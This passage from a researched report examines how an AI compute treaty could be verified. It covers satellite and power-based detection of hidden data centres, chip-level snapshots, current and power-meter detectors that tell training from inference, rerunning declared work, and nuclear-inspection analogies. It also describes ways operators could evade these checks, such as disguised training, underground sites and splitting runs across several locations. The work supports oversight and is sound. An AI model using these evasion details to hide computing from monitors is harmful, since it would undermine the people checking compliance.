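Permits and company statements provide many of the other details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on these and recommends satellite images as one of several methods for checking future agreements. American local governments often post building and air-quality permits online, so an analyst in Beijing could find many American sites. An American analyst has fewer public documents on Chinese sites, where a building often covers the substation. Still, Epoch AI has located and measured Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has a computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's.

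### What is visible at three sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, assuming about one kilowatt for each.

| | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Cooling equipment outside | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| Other buildings with similar equipment | Mostly very large ones | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 43% of US commercial buildings |
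| Data centres of all kinds above this power | 335 to 1,325 | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Others with a steady demand for power | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills | Cold stores and large hospitals | Millions of mid-size businesses |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can have a floor area of only about 2,000 square metres. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious. But 3% of every million smaller buildings is still 30,000, so the analyst also has to judge the size and arrangement of the towers.

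A data centre a tenth of that size doesn't need cooling towers, and its chillers look like those at a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but these don't help much when the cooling equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning, and a state can close its airspace.

Electricity records offer a separate clue, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night while a data centre's demand stays fairly flat. But many other customers also use power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, averaging about 75 megawatts each, so a 10-megawatt site wouldn't stand out by its power use alone. Inspectors would also need to get the records from the utility company.

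Heat has the same ambiguity, because bitcoin mines and AI data centres both give off a lot of it. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, released one that it says reveals activity inside a large computing site in Texas, which belonged to a bitcoin mining company. A thermal image could still help an inspector check whether a site is in use.

The counts of data centres in the table come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought they had probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. Companies have built many more since, so the true numbers are probably higher. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the amount of computing that fits in an inconspicuous building will keep rising. Ten megawatts supports about 7,700 H100s, including the rest of the server, but about 12,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2.

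### Clymer's image classifier

The claim that analysts can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts rests mainly on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that tries to tell data centres from other buildings in images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

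Four sites are too few to show that the program fails on small data centres in general. If it could really find half of them, it would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time:

**0.5^4 = 1/16 ≈ 6%**

The sample also had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The program might start to fail anywhere in that range, or between 3,200 and 10,000 H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each.

The perfect score on large sites is encouraging, but it needs a large sample behind it. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 would be consistent with missing one site in seven. An inspector would also care about false alarms. If the program mistook one ordinary building in a thousand for a data centre, it would produce a thousand false leads for every million buildings it checked. Clymer needed to know the right answers to score the program, so he could test it only on data centres that someone had already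 identified, and secret ones might look different.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on a single analysis. They take it to show that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller sites are undetectable.

Epoch AI's experience suggests that a search in practice may miss much larger sites. It says its approach can miss many data centres under 100 megawatts, ten times the size at which Clymer's program did well. Large data centres can also be hard to identify. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Epoch AI also isn't trying to find every site, so a treaty body that searched systematically should do better.

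### What a hidden cluster could train

At 40% utilisation, the speed of 10,000 H100s is:

**10,000 × 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s**

They would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days and perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach each proposed ceiling and, for comparison, 10^26 FLOP.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
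| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

A lower ceiling is safer in theory because it allows only weaker models, but it is much harder to enforce. Exceeding a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP within a year would take over 80,000 H100s, drawing more than 100 megawatts. Exceeding 10^26 FLOP in that time would take about 8,000, close to the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten expect analysts to find. Exceeding MIRI's ceiling would take only 100 chips in a container, and no inspector could identify that container by its cooling equipment or power use.

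MIRI's sixteen-chip rule would have inspectors look for even smaller sites. Honest owners would mostly comply. Physical detection is very unlikely to catch owners who hide their chips, so for small clusters the draft depends on chip registers, informants and the fear of punishment.

The harm that the small clusters could do is less clear. A model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would be weaker than many that people can already download, unless training methods had improved a lot. Post-training an existing model is more worrying, because a site with 100 chips could exceed MIRI's post-training limit in about a month.

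A state could also divide the work among several hidden sites. If it put 1,000 H100s at each of eight sites and linked them with DiLoCo, which lets sites exchange updates less often, the chips could together perform about 10^26 FLOP in a year. Given the efficiency loss that Epoch AI calculates for eight sites, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained at a single site with 7 × 10^25 FLOP. However, each extra site gives inspectors another chance to discover the operation. If they had a 20% chance of finding each site independently, they would have an 83% chance of finding at least one.

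### Deliberate concealment

The estimates for satellite images and power records assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could disguise the building, put it underground or generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out completely. They consider the range from 10,000 to 100,000 uncertain, and say that researchers have not studied concealment enough.

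Ground sensors can pick up vibration from machinery, including underground machinery, but someone has to place them near the suspected site. They are therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish data centres from other underground facilities. Intercepting internet traffic wouldn't necessarily help either, since most of the communication in a training run stays inside the building.

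Undeclared chips might also be inside a declared data centre, where heat and heavy power use are expected. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check for hidden rooms.

Combining methods helps because they fail in different circumstances. A building that looks like a warehouse may draw far more power than a warehouse needs, and a site with its own generators may have conspicuous cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips. To stay hidden, a state that evaded the chip register would also have to get these components without placing suspicious orders.

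### Spies and whistleblowers

The most plausible reply to Koopmanschap and Barten is that governments have better ways of finding secret sites than researchers using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten accept this, and say that public information gives no good basis for estimating what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as possible sources, none of which depends on how a building looks from outside.

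The number of people who know about a site matters a great deal here. As an illustration, suppose that each of them has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year:

**chance of disclosure = 1 − 0.99^(number of people)**

With 500 people, the chance that at least one talks is over 99%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 20 it is 18%. The real probabilities would depend on the country, the secrecy of the project and the protection offered to informants. Smaller sites need fewer staff, so this method also becomes less effective as the treaty's limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about public records, noting that a small site attracts less attention and leaves fewer documents.

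Treaty members would also have unequal access to intelligence. The US and China could each search for the other's sites, while most other members would have to trust what those two told them. An agency with good evidence might keep it secret to protect its source.

A tip or a suspicious image would usually have to be followed by an inspection. If the US or China used its veto under MIRI's draft to block the inspection, the other might never learn what was inside a suspicious building it had found.

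## Whether inspectors can tell what chips are doing without learning secrets

Inspectors who find a data centre cannot tell by looking at it whether its chips are being used to break a treaty. The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. The owner could show which by opening its code, data and models to inspection, but no government would hand these to a rival. A treaty therefore needs evidence of what the chips are doing that reveals as little else as possible.

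### Snapshots, records and random checks

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that much later work refers to. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would briefly freeze the chip and save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would keep only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. The hash doesn't reveal the model, but if anyone altered the copy, the hash would no longer match.

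The developer would also keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the record of the run it came from. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would rerun only parts of it, using a procedure that hid the data from them. Each saved piece of a model consists of millions or billions of numbers, so inventing a false record that led to the same piece would probably be very hard. Shavit considers this plausible but did not prove it.

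Inspectors would still have to examine some chips in person, because an owner with unlimited physical access could tamper with the built-in software. A random sample is enough, as it is for missing chips. If 1% of the chips took part in forbidden training and inspectors checked 300, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The result is almost the same whether the owner has 30,000 chips or 3 million. But a large run can still use a tiny share of the world's chips. About 3,900 H100s working at full speed could perform 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, and they would make up only 0.04% of 10 million chips. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, inspectors would have to check about 6,300 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching the run.

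Shavit also calculated how many inspectors would be needed in a future with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Together, those chips would have about one and a half times the AI computing power that companies had bought by the end of 2025. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the job would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The other rows in the table apply the same calculation to other limits.

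| Run to detect | Chips checked per year | Inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 million | 2,300 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 232,000 | 232 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 23,000 | 23 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,300 | 2 |

Enforcing MIRI's ceiling this way would take about eight times as many inspectors as the IAEA had. The calculation also covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit can't be used to show a violation. Inspectors could allow for this by aiming at half the limit, which would double the number of checks.

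The scheme is still a design, and Shavit presented it partly as a list of problems for others to solve. Many chips already sold lack the security features the scheme needs. He also knew of no reliable way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues combine several approaches into six layers, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. Each layer is meant to be enough to verify compliance by itself, so that a treaty could survive the failure of one or two. The last column of the table is based on the experiments and pilots described below.

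| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Log traces of each chip's work for confidential analysis | Depends on the chip's suppliers, and owners may have to replace insecure chips | Some features are common, but treaty checks based on them are designs |
| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Engineers are building a pilot on one rack |
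| Physical sensors | Measure power, for example, and check that declared work accounts for it | Needs separate computers that both sides trust | Tests on single chips and in simulation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Usable now |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well | Usable now |
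| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the other side's help | Other parties can't easily check the findings | Usable now |

Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. They expect states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but nobody has yet built or tested many of them.

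In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the evidence confidentially. The estimate already allows for rapid progress in methods and for training spread over many small sites. It does not cover AI-enabled weapons, which Harack and colleagues expect to remain very hard to verify.

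### Checks inside the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes three levels of detail for checks built into chips. Compute accounting measures how much work a chip does. Workload classification identifies the kind of work, such as training. Detailed verification confirms particular facts about a job without exposing its code or data.

The level a treaty needs depends on its rules. Compute accounting might be enough to show that a small cluster couldn't have reached a ceiling. At a large site that serves customers, inspectors would also need classification, because most of the operations would be permitted inference. A rule that developers must test certain models would need the third level.

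Until recently, classifying what chips are doing was largely an idea. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) noted that someone still had to collect examples of permitted and forbidden work and develop programs to tell them apart. Several groups have since collected such examples. The paper also suggested that a language model running inside the data centre could read the chips' logs and look for disguised work.

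### Telling training from inference

Training leaves physical traces that inference doesn't, because during training the chip also works backwards from the error and updates the model's parameters. During the update, the chip mostly waits for memory, so it briefly draws less current.

Four experiments from 2026 use these differences:

| Experiment | What it measured | Test material | Main result | Hardest disguise |
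| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip's own sensors, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models | 98.2% of jobs classified correctly | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cables, 10 million times a second | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one H200 | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
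| Kimpson | Current in the same kind of cable, 200,000 times a second | 23.4 hours on one H200 | All 188 hidden training episodes detected | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a whole data centre, 20 times a second | Simulated data | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training using sensors that are already in Nvidia's chips and don't slow them down. Over five rounds, they alternately improved their detector and invented ways to disguise training. When they tested it on new disguises, it detected at least 90% of the training in 15 of 20 groups. Detectors fitted to one model of data-centre chip worked well on others, but those fitted to consumer cards often failed on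 data-centre chips. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a treaty could rely on them only if the chip protected them from tampering.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables. They tested 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a disguise that works would slow a developer down. But inspectors would need physical access to install such a probe, and probably a permanent presence to guard it.

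Both detectors learned from examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors don't have to guess how an operator might cheat. The alarm typically came three seconds after hidden training began.

That method depends on a good recording of the permitted work. If inspectors leave out some permitted activity, the alarm goes off almost constantly, so they know something is wrong. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors can test the alarm by occasionally running known training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't reveal every kind of corruption.

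Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is very good for one chip, but at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which is reasonable for a large training run but less so for a small one. The test model also had only 168 million parameters.

A single meter for the building would be much simpler to install. The chips in a large training run pause about once a second to exchange corrections, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. Two meter readings a second would be enough. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day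 the program caught at least 87% of the disguised runs.

In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. If the same held for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, the developer would need roughly 62,000 to 117,000 H100s instead of 32,000. The extra chips would be harder to hide from a register, so the two kinds of check would complement each other. However, no one has tried the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would trigger false alarms.

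The forbidden work in these tests was ordinary training and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to recognise, because the model uses inference to attempt tasks. To enforce a strict limit on post-training, such as MIRI's, inspectors would need to know where the attempts were sent and what the developer did with them. Telling training from inference would help even less in enforcing a cap on research computing, since permitted and restricted jobs can be physically identical.

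### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors can also ask the operator to declare each job and then rerun a sample themselves. If a site claimed that it was only serving an approved model to customers, inspectors would give the same model some of the same requests and compare the answers. They would also add up the computing used by the declared jobs. If the total were only 70% of the amount estimated from power-meter readings, the operator would have to account for the rest.

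Exact comparison used to look impossible, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which researchers ran one prompt through one model 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different outputs. This happens because chips round off numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it first adds the two 4s and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,010.

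*DiFR* uses statistics to work around this. One version compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations, and from only two output tokens it detected almost perfectly whether a provider had substituted a lower-precision copy of the model. But an operator could still hide something in the small differences that remain unexplained.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of the differences aren't random. Except in a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order, results were identical down to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the way the work was divided and the number of requests processed together all stayed the same. Most of these conditions are fixed while a site is running, so the operator would have little extra to record. An earlier solution, which forced the software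 to calculate in the same way every time, reduced the chips' output by about 20%.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. It matched a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. This could help treaty inspectors, who might not trust, or be able to buy, the chips they were checking. Reproducing the rounding of Huawei's chips would take similar work, and the results cover inference rather than training.

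Operators might still leave jobs out of the declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every data link into and out of a site. The operator would store all the traffic, and inspectors would receive only hashes. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the corresponding data against the declared work. With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in 1,000.

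The gateway would also limit what inspectors could learn. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would let the operator see everything sent to the inspectors, so that no hidden information could leave with the hashes. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the monitored cables, but it would not stop that work inside the building.

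Some hardware trials have begun. The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with *DiFR* on a rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test bed of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat Lucid's checks and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo has an interest in the field's success, and it hosted the H200s used by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson. Tests on other companies' equipment would make those results more convincing.

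### Inspectors, cameras and interviews

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding level of AI audit is not yet feasible. It would involve short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

Inspectors and cameras cannot see what a chip is calculating, but they can count chips, check seals and notice if someone moves or rewires equipment. The technical methods depend on these physical checks, because a current probe is useless if the operator can reach it, and the proposed gateway works only if no unmonitored cable leaves the building.

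Staff may know what a computing job was for, which sensors cannot measure. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could therefore help inspectors check compliance with rules about the purpose of research and detect undeclared training. But Baker and colleagues warn that if lie-detection technology ever improved enough to be useful, governments could abuse it.

### Access that reassures also exposes

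Even if all these methods worked, governments might refuse to allow them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state needs enough access to see whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so countries can count them by satellite. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets. Data centres fall between these cases. Large ones are fairly easy to find, but a single site may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. An inspector checking that a training run stayed under a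 threshold might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its chips and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of neural networks. One side could therefore use probes meant for verification to steal the other's secrets. Taking fewer readings might partly solve this. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so a treaty could limit probes to the slowest rate that still works. A meter for the whole building, taking two readings a second, would presumably reveal even less.

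Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore everything else. He doubts that anyone can fully achieve this against a hostile government. Inspectors might store harmless-looking data and learn much more from it with future AI. He thinks better analysis can make agreement harder, because a state that lets inspectors in risks revealing more.

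### Three inspections or seven

How much doubt a government will tolerate is a political choice. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted the need for some on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. They failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

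Daley stresses that neither number came from seismologists. The science could do little to settle the matter. Suppose one of 100 suspicious tremors in a year was a secret test, and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. Seven visits would have a 7% chance of finding the test, and three would have a 3% chance. An opponent of the treaty could call both hopeless, while a supporter could say that either was enough to worry a cheat.

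He expects the same dispute over compute. Someone will have to decide how large an undeclared run the system must detect, how quickly and how reliably. Opponents can present every imaginable trick as proof that verification doesn't work. If negotiators respond with more intrusive checks, governments will fear spying more and restrict access, which will create new doubts. Daley would have independent teams test objections under conditions agreed beforehand and publish their conclusions without explaining how to cheat.

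### Where nuclear safeguards are a useful model

Nuclear safeguards show that rivals can accept inspections of technology with both civilian and military uses. Shavit notes that the same types of centrifuge can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and that states still set up an agency to check which they were making. Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles under the START treaties because it wanted the same assurance about American missiles. According to Harack and colleagues, late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles let governments consider a wider range of agreements.

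Nuclear inspections are a misleading guide to what chip inspectors would find. The IAEA keeps accounts of physical material, and enriched uranium is still enriched when inspectors arrive. A chip that has finished a forbidden training run looks like any other chip unless it stores a record of the run. Inspectors who find secret uranium can put it under guard, but by the time they discover a forbidden run, copies of the trained model may already be in several countries.

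Nuclear powers have also often accepted rough equality, since each could destroy the other. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have much less reason to accept equality. An AI treaty may also need faster technical preparation. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and AI models change too quickly for a similar schedule.

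### A treaty that only gives warning

Because of these difficulties, Daley considers a more modest treaty between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a compute threshold before starting it, and let the other monitor the run, but neither would have to limit its runs. This would reduce surprises, so a government that trusted the declarations could spend less on preparing for a sudden advance by its rival.

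Inspectors could accept more doubt under such a treaty than under a ban, but they would need answers sooner. Shavit's random checks are designed to catch a run within about a month of its end, by which time the developer could have copied the finished model. Inspectors could catch the run earlier by looking for smaller amounts of training. For a 90-day run, a power meter that recognised training within a day would be far more useful, even if it couldn't show what the model was for. Inspectors could settle the details afterwards using the records and reruns.

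Mutual warning appeals mainly to countries that expect the race to stay close. A government confident of a lasting lead would give up some of its advantage by announcing its training runs. Daley doesn't claim that Washington and Beijing currently share enough interest to reach a deal. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) wants a stronger pact that adds enforceable brakes to shared warning signs. She argues that the two governments wouldn't need to trust each other, but each would need enough confidence that the other was also restrained.

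In a joint US-Chinese paper, Shih and colleagues propose first turning broad aims into specific claims that someone can check. Their three approaches seem to correspond roughly to inspections and interviews (oversight-based), rerunning declared work (proof-based), and equipment such as meters and network taps (infrastructure-based). They regard the three as complementary and say some mechanisms are much less mature than others.

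The joint research that Shih and colleagues call for could start with the short parallel or unofficial exercises that Daley suggests. Agencies, laboratories and chip makers would test what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. These exercises could begin before governments settle on a threshold or argue over the number of inspections.
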